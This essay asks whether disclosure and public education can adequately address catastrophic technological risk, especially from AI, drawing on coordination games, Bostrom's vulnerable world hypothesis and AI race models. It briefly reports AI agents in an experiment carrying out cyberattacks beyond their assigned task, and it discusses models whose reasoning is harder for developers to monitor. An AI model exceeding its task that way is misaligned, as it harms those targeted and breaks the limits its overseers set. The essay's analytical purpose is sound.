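# Whether Transparency and Public Education Are Adequate Responses to Global Catastrophic Risks from Technology

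## What disclosure and public education are meant to do

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm worldwide, up to and including human extinction. The usual examples from technology are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and a loss of human control over artificial intelligence (AI). Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, describe such hazards as "ruinous, or terminal, to the whole of humanity". People who warn of them tend to want developers and governments to disclose what they know, and the public to learn about the danger. Whether that is an adequate response depends on what information can do and who is in a position to act on it.

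These technologies usually promise something people want. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) compares the choice of whether to develop them to Russian roulette for a million dollars. A healthy and comfortable person would refuse to play, while someone sick and broke would start to consider what the money could buy. An early case came in 1945, when some of the physicists behind the first atomic bomb worried that the test explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought the chance was exceptionally small but wrote that further work on the question was "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and the public knew about neither the bomb nor the calculation.

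### The basic terms

Transparency means that developers or governments disclose what they are building, what it can do, what dangers they have found and what they are doing about them. A restaurant is being transparent when it posts its hygiene grade in the window. The closest equivalent in AI is the system card, in which a developer summarises its tests of a new model. Public education means deliberate efforts to help the general public understand a risk, through teaching, campaigns, media or open warnings. Anti-smoking campaigns are one example. Either can happen without the other, since a developer can disclose a danger only to a few experts, and a campaign can teach millions of people about a danger that no developer has admitted.

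An external cost is harm that an action causes to people other than the person who chose it. For example, a motorcyclist who enjoys riding with a loud engine at three in the morning keeps the neighbours awake. Nathan and Hyams report that some scholars see the risk from new technology in the same way. Researchers who work out how to make a dangerous pathogen bear almost none of the harm if that knowledge later leads to disaster. The 1945 test was an extreme case, since a few people risked everyone's lives by relying on their own calculations.

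A coordination failure is an outcome worse for everyone than one they could reach together. At a concert, the front row stands to see better, the row behind has to stand too, and soon everyone is standing with the same view they had before. AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems* explains that intelligent agents can produce a result none of them wants without any malice, just by acting rationally in their own interest. Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, puts coordination at the centre of the AI problem. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he observes that if humanity could coordinate perfectly, it could decline every experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing an uncontrolled AI. But humanity is made up of billions of people divided among countries and corporations.

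People who hope to repair such failures often look to common knowledge and commitment. Common knowledge exists when everyone knows a thing, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Ten people in a meeting may all think a plan is bad but keep quiet for fear of being the only one. After a show of hands, they know nothing new about the plan itself, but they dare to object because they can all see that the others agree. A commitment is a promise that the promiser can't break, or can't break without losing something. A smoker can commit to quitting by giving a friend a thousand dollars to keep in case of a relapse, but not by merely announcing the plan to quit.

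### From disclosure to changed conduct

Information does not reduce a risk by existing. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, examined eighteen disclosure policies and drew the path from published fact to lower risk as an "action cycle" between those who disclose and those who use what they learn. Spelled out, the path has five links:

1. Someone discloses a fact about a risk.
2. Someone else receives the fact and understands it.
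3. That person can do something about it.
4. What the person does costs the risk-maker something.
5. The risk-maker changes course in a way that lowers the risk.

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades show disclosure working at each step, from informing the public to reducing harm. Since 1997, restaurants there have posted their inspection results as a letter grade at the entrance. Diners know letter grades from school, and they see them when choosing where to eat, usually with another restaurant nearby. Fung and colleagues cite research finding that C-graded restaurants lost revenue, hygiene improved, and hospital admissions for food-related illness dropped significantly.

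They also distinguish a policy that has effects from one that is effective. If shoppers read a nutrition label and switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, the label has changed their behaviour without reducing heart disease, which was its purpose. Similarly, a policy meant to address larger dangers has an effect if it frightens the public, but it is effective only if it leads developers to behave more safely.

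Disclosure and public education can fail at any step. Since 1983 federal rules have required American employers to tell workers about hazardous chemicals. One study found that workers understood only about 60 percent of the information on the data sheets, and many workers find it daunting to change jobs or persuade managers to use a different chemical. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the Bush administration introduced in 2002 reached the whole country but left millions of people unsure what to do. Those who create the risks can also respond in ways that help nobody. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, recall that a labelling rule meant to protect people with sesame allergies led more foods to list sesame, because companies were unlikely to be penalised for over-reporting. They expect similar trouble when AI developers must describe their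 training data. Few readers can digest a full account, and customers who dislike what they read may have no better alternative, since most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get.

The third link is the hard one for a global catastrophic risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, points out that seat belts and tobacco rules let individuals cut much of their own risk, whereas nobody can meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society once the systems are in wide use. Cancelling a chatbot subscription does not lower a person's risk of catastrophe in the way that avoiding a dirty restaurant lowers the risk of food poisoning. Information about this sort of danger can therefore help only if people use it to change what the developer does, and most of the public can do that only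 by acting together.

Public education is meant to supply understanding at the second link of the chain and, by making many people care at once, some power at the third. Fung and colleagues assume that most disclosure leaves people's goals unchanged, but they cite anti-smoking education as a campaign that changed what people wanted, so that disclosure could then help them act on it.

### Who can act on what they learn

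Customers can respond to a disclosure by taking their money elsewhere, and investors can sell or refuse to lend. The oldest American disclosure system, the financial reporting that Congress imposed in 1933 and 1934, was made for investors. Both groups respond readily to a danger that threatens their own health or returns. They have much less reason to act on a danger spread over the whole world because, like the company, they would leave most of the harm to others.

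Staff are often the first to know of a danger, and they can refuse work, resign or go public. In 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, signed an open letter asking for a right to warn. Bommasani and colleagues note that many whistleblower protections cover reports of lawbreaking, so they may not protect an employee who reports that a company released a model in breach of its own safety policy, which may be legal.

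Voters cannot halt a project themselves, but they can reward or punish the legislators who can. Legislators and agencies have the strongest tools, such as binding standards, taxes and bans, and disclosure helps them decide whether to use these tools and where to focus limited enforcement. It is less certain that public alarm will move governments to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI governance needs public engagement, but that communication built around extinction has not produced sustained mobilisation. Nathan and Hyams interviewed sixteen people with policy roles in AI or biotechnology, most of them in or close to government, and several thought that better systems come only after a disaster of some size. Sixteen interviews prove little about governments in general, but if these interviewees are right, the usual political process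 is badly suited to a risk whose first disaster could leave no chance to reform afterwards.

Ordinary disclosure policy tends to overlook rivals as an audience. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that most developers value readable reasoning, but that each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without assurance that competitors will do the same. Shared disclosure could provide that assurance. In their main example, however, disclosure did not prevent a release. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The company drew heavy scrutiny and its reputation suffered somewhat, but not enough to change its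 decision to release the model.

Disclosure can also push rivals to move faster. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that openness about AI research could intensify a race, meaning a competition to develop a technology first in which caution slows developers down. The paper rates this risk as minimal because regulators and outside experts would gain better oversight. Better oversight is a reason to think disclosure worthwhile, but it doesn't establish how competitors would respond.

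Other states can match a build-up, match a restraint, or offer a deal. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a deal in its 2026 "Plan A". The United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly and let each other see all AI research, then discuss, and perhaps ban, whatever worried either side. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member of the AI evaluation group METR, welcomes the idea partly because researchers at competing companies would make excellent watchdogs, with the most relevant expertise and the best incentives. The post also acknowledges that companies would lose enormously valuable intellectual property and that the United States would give up a large part of its lead.

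### Three meanings of "adequate"

A measure can be adequate in the weak sense of being helpful, meaning that it lowers the risk. It can also be necessary, meaning that no other response works without it, or sufficient, meaning that it reduces the risk to a tolerable level by itself. A medical diagnosis, for example, is helpful and is necessary for most treatments, but it is not sufficient because it does not cure the patient.

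Arguments about openness often confuse the claims that disclosure is helpful, that it is sufficient, and that it is necessary. Evidence that a disclosure law improved a company's conduct shows only that disclosure helps. If companies carried on regardless, disclosure was insufficient in that case, but stronger measures might still have depended on it. Even when information is necessary, a regulator may need it when the public does not. When the US Congress dealt with lead in gasoline, it could have required labels and left the choice to drivers. It banned leaded gasoline instead, because labels would have left some communities' children exposed to more lead than others. Somebody had to know that lead was harmful, but the ban did not depend on each driver knowing it.

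Fung and colleagues, who favour disclosure for suitable problems, argue that it works best where a lack of information contributes substantially to the problem, people agree how to measure improvement, and unequal results are acceptable. An asteroid, for example, could not have been stopped with the technology of 2007, however much information people had. They attribute global warming mainly to overuse of a shared resource and only secondarily to missing information, so they recommend incentives such as tradable pollution allowances. They describe disclosure as a complement to other public action, not a replacement. By these criteria, a global catastrophic risk from technology is a poor candidate for disclosure alone, because a catastrophe that reaches everyone leaves no room for unequal results.

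### The dispute over openness

Legislators have long favored disclosure. According to The American Prospect, Fung and colleagues counted 133 federal disclosure measures between 1996 and 2005 alone. *Targeting Transparency*, by Weil, Graham and Fung, explains that governments turn to disclosure when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but both supported transparency. In FAI's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they called it "the key to making AI go well". They argued that if the public and even many experts do not know what AI companies are building, a democracy cannot deliberate about it and may pass ill-informed laws, or none when laws are needed. They added that transparency has fewer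 downsides than other regulation and is more likely to win wide support.

Others stress liberty. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said that under disclosure rules companies are not told what to do and are only asked for the information needed to check whether they are telling the truth. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argued from the state of the science, warning that methods for testing models go out of date within months, so rigid standards would backfire. Published safety plans and test results, it said, would give policymakers evidence on whether to go further. Anthropic had earlier called transparency, if done thoughtfully, a "low-cost, high-impact" way to gather such evidence.

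*The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, states the opposing view most bluntly. It argues that the problem is "the absence of a forcing function that overrides race dynamics", rather than a lack of awareness, transparency or goodwill. A forcing function is an external standard that a developer must meet before it may release a model. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly argues that unless government examines developers, the minimum safety standards are whatever developers promise. Another objection to relying on the public is practical, since many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore calls for outside auditors with access to them.

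Some defenders of disclosure now want more than disclosure. Eleven months after Anthropic argued for starting with openness, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that AI was advancing so fast that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient", and proposed giving governments legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases. The full framework from Anthropic (2026) keeps disclosure as the record that evaluators and officials work from, and adds independent review and penalties. Kokotajlo, who discussed the AI Futures Project's scenarios with Lawfare, has moved in the same direction, since Plan A combines openness with a power to forbid. None of these works claims that disclosure will be sufficient permanently. The disagreement is over how much more is needed and how soon.

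How much disclosure and public education can achieve depends largely on why the danger persists. If it persists because too few people understand it, teaching them could help a great deal. *Coordination by common knowledge*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the hopeful view that shared understanding of the danger could bring about the restraint that others think impossible. If the danger persists because each developer expects to lose by stopping alone, better-informed developers may carry on as before. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that the obstacle is as large as people suppose, and points to four people who seem to be giving in to the race while saying that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. A public campaign would tell these four little about the danger that they don't already know. Their case may mean that agreement is within reach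 because so few people are involved, or that knowing about a danger gives little protection against the pressure to race.

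## Why information may leave a coordination failure in place

People can fully understand a danger and still have a selfish reason to create it. Suppose an AI developer worth $1 trillion can take a step that would earn it $10 billion, with a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected harm (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) is $100 billion. But the developer can lose no more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. On average, taking the step makes the developer $9 billion better off and the world as a whole $90 billion worse off.

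Even if the developer published all these figures and every school taught them, a board that cared only about profit would approve the step, unless those who learned the figures could penalize the company. New facts would change the board's mind only if they showed that the danger was much greater. The world should refuse once the chance of disaster rises above 0.01 percent, but the developer has no selfish reason to refuse until it passes 1 percent. If the true figure lies between the two, learning it won't make the developer more careful.

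Firms have more reason to prevent harm when the people at risk are their own customers, who can refuse a dangerous product or pay less for it. But as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a car with bad brakes also threatens pedestrians, who had no part in the sale. Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars in 2018 over a possible brake fault. Firms tend to spend too little on preventing such external costs because they don't pay them.

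Competition makes the problem worse because, if a rival will take the same dangerous step anyway, a developer that holds back gives up $10 billion without preventing the danger. How much this matters depends on the value of being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants sometimes do better by copying the leader's research, in which case there is less reason to hurry.

### Scores for racing and restraint

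Game theorists study such rivalries by giving each party a score for each outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better without restraint, whatever the other does. Two athletes considering a banned drug are in this position if nobody tests for it. Each gains an edge by taking it, but if both take it, neither has an edge and both have the side effects. The table shows the same situation for two AI developers, A and B, with A's score first in each cell.

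| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose A and B must each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing gets A one more point in either case, so nothing A learns about B's intentions can make restraint the better choice. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 points each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. This can happen even when both know all the payoffs. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, credits the psychologist Robyn Dawes with stressing in 1980 that such dilemmas persist even when everyone fully understands the harm.

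In an assurance game, each party prefers restraint if and only if it expects the other to show restraint. Two people moving a piano are in an assurance game, since each is willing to lift if the other does, but lifting alone would hurt their back without moving the piano.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In an assurance game, A's best choice depends on what A expects B to do. Let p be the probability A assigns to B's restraint. Restraint earns A an average of 3p, while racing earns 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is better whenever p is above one half. If A puts B's chance of restraint at 40 percent, racing earns more, 1.4 compared with 1.2. If A then learns that the true chance is 60 percent, restraint earns more, 1.8 compared with 1.6. Information about B's intentions can therefore be enough to produce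 restraint without fines or a treaty.

Information about a rival's plans has to be believable to help. A developer that secretly means to race scores 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival races, so it has as much reason as an honest developer to promise restraint. Evidence of what rivals are doing is therefore more useful than their announcements.

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to scores in the table. Cooperation is easier when joint restraint is very good for both parties, when a joint race would be very bad for both, when cheating brings little gain, and when restraining alone brings little loss. The fifth factor is trust, the p in the calculation. If the developer that restrained alone scored 0.5 instead of 0, restraint would be the better choice at any p above one third. Disclosure can raise trust and persuade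 developers that a joint race would be worse than they thought, but reducing the gain from cheating or the loss from restraining alone usually takes a rule or a contract.

News about the danger can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose the developers discover that any race, even by one of them, will do each of them 2 points of harm that they had overlooked. Racing alone now scores 2, which is less than the 3 for joint restraint, so restraint becomes the better choice for a developer that thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to restrain. If the overlooked harm were only half a point, racing alone would still score 3.5, and the discovery would not change either developer's choice. However large the harm, a developer that is certain its rival will race still scores one point more by racing too, because the harm occurs either way.

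*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern for two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. In its model, the outcome depends mostly on how much harm each state believes a loss of control would cause, relative to the benefit of winning safely. When this perceived harm is relatively low, both states race. When it is higher, they can be in an assurance game, and when it is highest, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. Because states act on the harm they perceive, a convincing warning could in principle move them from one situation to another.

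### When one person is enough

Both tables assume that everyone would rather avoid the disaster, but a few people might not. This possibility is central to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

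Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have the usual wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes four types of vulnerability.

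| Type | Bostrom's example | Cause of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A few people want to destroy, and the means are easy to get |
| 2a | Whichever nuclear power strikes first survives almost unharmed | Powerful states have strong reasons to do enormous damage |
| 2b | The climate warms by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage |
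| 0 | A physics experiment converts the planet into an exotic form of matter | Nobody foresees the danger |

Type 1 is the hardest for public education. Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" is the people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would lose a great deal themselves. If there were ten of them, each with a 10 percent chance per year of releasing a catastrophic pathogen, the chance that all ten failed in a given year would be 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the yearly risk would be about 65 percent. If education won over five of them, which would be a remarkable success for any campaign, the yearly risk would fall to about 41 percent. But if the other five kept trying, the chance of a disaster within ten years would still be over 99 percent.

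Halving the residual cuts the risk in this example by more than a third, but Bostrom suggests that a cut of 5 or 10 percent would be more plausible. His figure is lower because he doesn't assume that anyone knows how powerful the technology will be. It might let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so devastation might require thousands of willing people or only one. Halving the number of willing people prevents devastation only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. If the number required could fall anywhere across three to six powers of ten, each equally likely, a factor of two covers only 5 to 10 percent of the range.

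Moral persuasion does little better against Type 2b vulnerabilities. Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person who does it a fraction of a year's income, but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 percent might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became altruistic enough to raise that threshold from 1 to 2 percent, this would prevent disaster only when the saving was between 1 and 2 percent. He is more hopeful about Type 2a, because it involves only a few powerful actors, and changing the attitudes of some of them could help a great deal.

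Bostrom considers four remedies for a vulnerable world:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change the range of motives that people have.
3. Create extremely effective policing that can stop attacks before they happen.
4. Create global governance strong enough to solve coordination problems between states.

Public education is mostly an attempt to change people's motives, which Bostrom thinks offers only very partial protection. He sees similarly limited promise in restricting technology, although he favours slowing the most dangerous kinds. The remaining options are policing for Type 1 vulnerabilities and global governance for Type 2, where states themselves may be the danger. He adds that more risk assessment could lower the risk only by leading to some other countermeasure.

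His remedies could be dangerous too. In the most extreme policing he describes, everyone wears cameras and microphones that computers monitor continuously. He says almost nothing about the possible harms because he considers them already well known. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and points to the downsides of relying too heavily on governance. But even if Hanson is right about the trend, the arithmetic of the ten attackers still applies to any technology that makes mass destruction easy.

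### When facts do change the outcome

Sometimes the obstacle is ignorance. In Bostrom's Type 0, the people in charge would go ahead even if they were perfectly coordinated, because they have all made the same mistake about the danger. Someone who found and published the mistake could save everyone. American scientists made a smaller mistake of this kind in 1954. They expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons because they assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute. The other contributed even more, the yield was 15 megatons, and fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Nobody had a motive to cause this, and a correct calculation would have given the planners good reason to change the test.

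It can be hard to tell such a case from a coordination failure. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physicists of 1945 had calculated a 1 percent chance that their bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the matter. They would presumably have wanted all of humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that Nazi Germany wouldn't, so they might have tested the bomb despite knowing the odds.

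New facts have changed what AI developers say. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for "pacing", or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that his position had hardened because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because AI agents in an experiment involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed with him. Learning more about the danger made Amodei want an agreement, but his plan still depended on getting one, first among companies in democratic countries and then with other governments.

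A second doubt about the argument is that private and social interests in AI may not differ very much. An AI catastrophe could kill executives and shareholders along with everyone else. Askell and colleagues believe that many AI companies would like to keep risks close to the level that is best for society, and they warn that treating companies as if they only seek profit can make them behave that way. Even the profit motive alone may be enough to restrain companies. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that two selfish firms in their model will hold back if the danger to their future profits is high enough.

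Reputation could narrow the gap further. Amodei says that when recruits were asked to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them, other companies almost always became more interested in those practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but objects that Anthropic's strategy also encourages everyone to race towards superintelligence. If the industry's best practices are still inadequate, spreading them does little to offset the danger of a faster race.

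A developer's own exposure to a catastrophe restrains it less than one might expect. The firm in the $10 billion example stood to lose everything it had, but it bore only a hundredth of the harm. An executive's life is one of about eight billion at stake, and someone who would play Baum's game of Russian roulette for a large enough prize might also impose that risk on everyone else. Executives with better motives still face competition. Askell and colleagues see a collective action problem in AI because they think competition pushes companies to take more risk than they want. Good motives therefore help most by moving developers from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game, where they still have to convince each other that they will cooperate.

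A further objection is that information creates the demand for institutions, since people don't ask for rules against dangers they have never heard of. Microsoft publicly warned that facial recognition could violate people's privacy and suppress political speech, and it called for regulation that would make all companies invest in safeguards. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is a good reason to think information may be necessary, but the demand it creates can go unmet for a long time. President Trump dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's essay.

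### Rules without a government

People can also solve coordination problems without waiting for a government. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described how people who share a pasture or fishery that nobody owns can destroy it, each by taking a little more. The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed in 1990 that communities can prevent this by designing their own institutions. Dasdan lists the conditions that helped them: small groups, clear boundaries, the ability to monitor, and graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated offences. A fisher who takes too much might lose a day's catch the first time and the right to fish after the fifth.

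Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. The group is small, because only a few companies can train the most capable models. Amodei has proposed that each of them give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which would allow monitoring. Graduated sanctions fit less well, because they work only if the community survives the first offence. A village left poorer by a season of overfishing can still fine the culprit, but a developer that loses control of a sufficiently dangerous system might leave nobody able to punish it.

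Besides sharing information, the communities Ostrom studied made rules, watched one another and punished cheats. Her findings are strong evidence against the claim that only a state can end a coordination failure, but they don't support the idea that people who understand a shared danger can do without rules.

Dasdan is pessimistic about AI and rates it a harder coordination problem than nuclear weapons. That judgement rests on five conditions: there are several independent actors, their choices harm others, each does better by racing whatever the others do, all would do better if everyone held back, and enforcement faces serious obstacles. The third condition holds in a prisoner's dilemma but not in an assurance game, where each actor prefers to stop if the others stop. If AI developers have that preference, the third condition fails and Dasdan's case is weaker.

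### Which game AI developers are playing

The best-known evidence comes from the World Economic Forum's January 2026 meeting in Davos, where Amodei appeared with Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but "would require some coordination". Amodei expected powerful AI to arrive sooner than Hassabis did, but said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. When the moderator replied that Amodei could just slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out.

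Hassabis went further in another panel. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, he was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and replied, "I think so." Amodei's position is less certain. Transformer quotes him as saying of a slowdown, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world," but the World Economic Forum's automated speech-recognition transcript attributes those words to Hassabis. Amodei clearly wanted more time, but nobody in either account asks him about a pause that everyone would join.

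Transformer calls the situation in these remarks a prisoner's dilemma, while Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, read the remarks as a sign that each company wants to slow down if its competitors do too, which describes an assurance game. The right reading depends on what Hassabis meant by "I think so". If he meant that he prefers everyone pausing to nobody pausing, his answer fits both games, because joint restraint beats a joint race in both tables. If he meant that he would stop even when his rivals had already stopped and he could pull ahead of them, he is playing an assurance game, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing to get the 4 points.

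Amodei may be playing different games with different rivals. When he talks about Hassabis, he sounds like a player in an assurance game. With China, he wants an enforceable agreement, which a player in a prisoner's dilemma would need. But a player in an assurance game with very little trust in the other side might also ask for one.

Companies' actions are better evidence than what their leaders say on stage. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work. A selfish player in a strict prisoner's dilemma would never hold back alone, so the pause counts somewhat against that description. But it is only one pause, and companies also have commercial reasons to secure their models. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of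 pausing as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without losing ground. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to limits they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. He did not specify the first limit or when it might take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

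According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord on superintelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Trump described it as "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Such a pledge could be enough to secure cooperation in an assurance game if each company believed the others would keep it, but in a prisoner's dilemma each company would gain by breaking it.

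Governments may see the stakes differently from the companies. Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, points out that such beliefs put the advantage of winning at its maximum in Roussel and colleagues' model, which leaves the least room for a stable agreement. Roussel and colleagues think the room for agreement is small but growing, as experts and the public come to see a loss of control as more harmful.

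Their model also includes a situation they call Subversion, in which the leading state pauses for fear of catastrophe while the trailing state races to overtake it. The column treats Amodei's essay as a response to this situation, because he wants the United States to slow down while chip controls stop China from catching up. It argues that the trailing state in the model stops racing when it comes to fear catastrophe more, not when it runs short of chips. The column criticizes Amodei's essay for spending three paragraphs on chips and only one sentence on sharing data about dangerous incidents with Beijing. If the column is right about the model, sharing evidence of danger with a rival government might do more good than using it in a public campaign at home.

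## What rivals in a technology race do when they can see each other

Sharing evidence with a rival helps only if the rival then acts more safely. Economists and political scientists have built several mathematical models of when that happens. These models include factors the payoff tables leave out, such as how far ahead one side is, how much speed it loses by being careful, and how soon it learns what the other side is doing. Their results conflict. In one early, influential model, rivals who know each other's strength are often more likely to cause a disaster.

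### Why close rivals cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.8 scores 0.7, so it loses to a weaker but more reckless team with a capability of 1 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.8.

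The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − e if another team succeeds instead, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Giving up all safety adds only 1 point to a team's score, so when the range μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race.

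Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The risk of disaster depends on what the teams know.

| What each team knows | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 1 − μ/(en) if μ is below en; otherwise 0 |
| Only its own capability | With k = en − e + 1: 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) if μ is below k; otherwise k^n/((n + 1)μ^n) |
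| Every team's capability | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e; otherwise the same plus (μ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n) |

If two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2 know nothing about capabilities and are both fully safe, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to about 55 percent, but a tenth of its wins end in disaster, so its chance of winning safely falls to about 49 percent. Neither team has a reason to cut safety, so both stay fully safe and the risk of disaster is 0.

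If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 expects to be behind, so it takes more risk and chooses a safety level of 0.2. A team with a capability of 2 can choose a safety level of 1, which is completely safe. The danger comes from races between two weak teams, because then the winner is weak too. The average risk across all possible pairs of teams is 1/3.

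When the teams can see each other, the leader's safety level equals its lead. Losing is worth nothing to the weaker team, so it would give up almost all its precautions for some chance of winning. If the leader is ahead by 0.1 but keeps its safety at 0.3, the weaker team can overtake it by dropping its own safety below 0.2. To stay in front, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.1, which makes disaster 90 percent likely. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can be fully safe, but two teams with random capabilities between 0 and 2 are less than 1 apart three times out of four. The average risk of disaster for such teams is 5/12, or about 42 percent.

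Seeing each other doesn't always make things worse than private knowledge does. The formulas give these risks for other races:

| Teams | Enmity | Capability range | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the third row, where enmity is moderate and skill counts for less, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Teams that know only their own capability now take large risks at every level of capability, while teams that can see each other still take fewer risks whenever one has a clear lead.

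Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share more when enmity and the importance of skill are low, and to keep their knowledge private when either is high. They also recommend reducing enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. But they admit that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust such agreements need.

The warning applies to information about how capable the teams are. Every team in the model already knows exactly how dangerous its choices are, so it would learn nothing if someone published a newly discovered flaw. A developer may release both kinds of information in a system card, which reports an AI model's capabilities and the dangers found in testing.

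### When luck helps decide the winner

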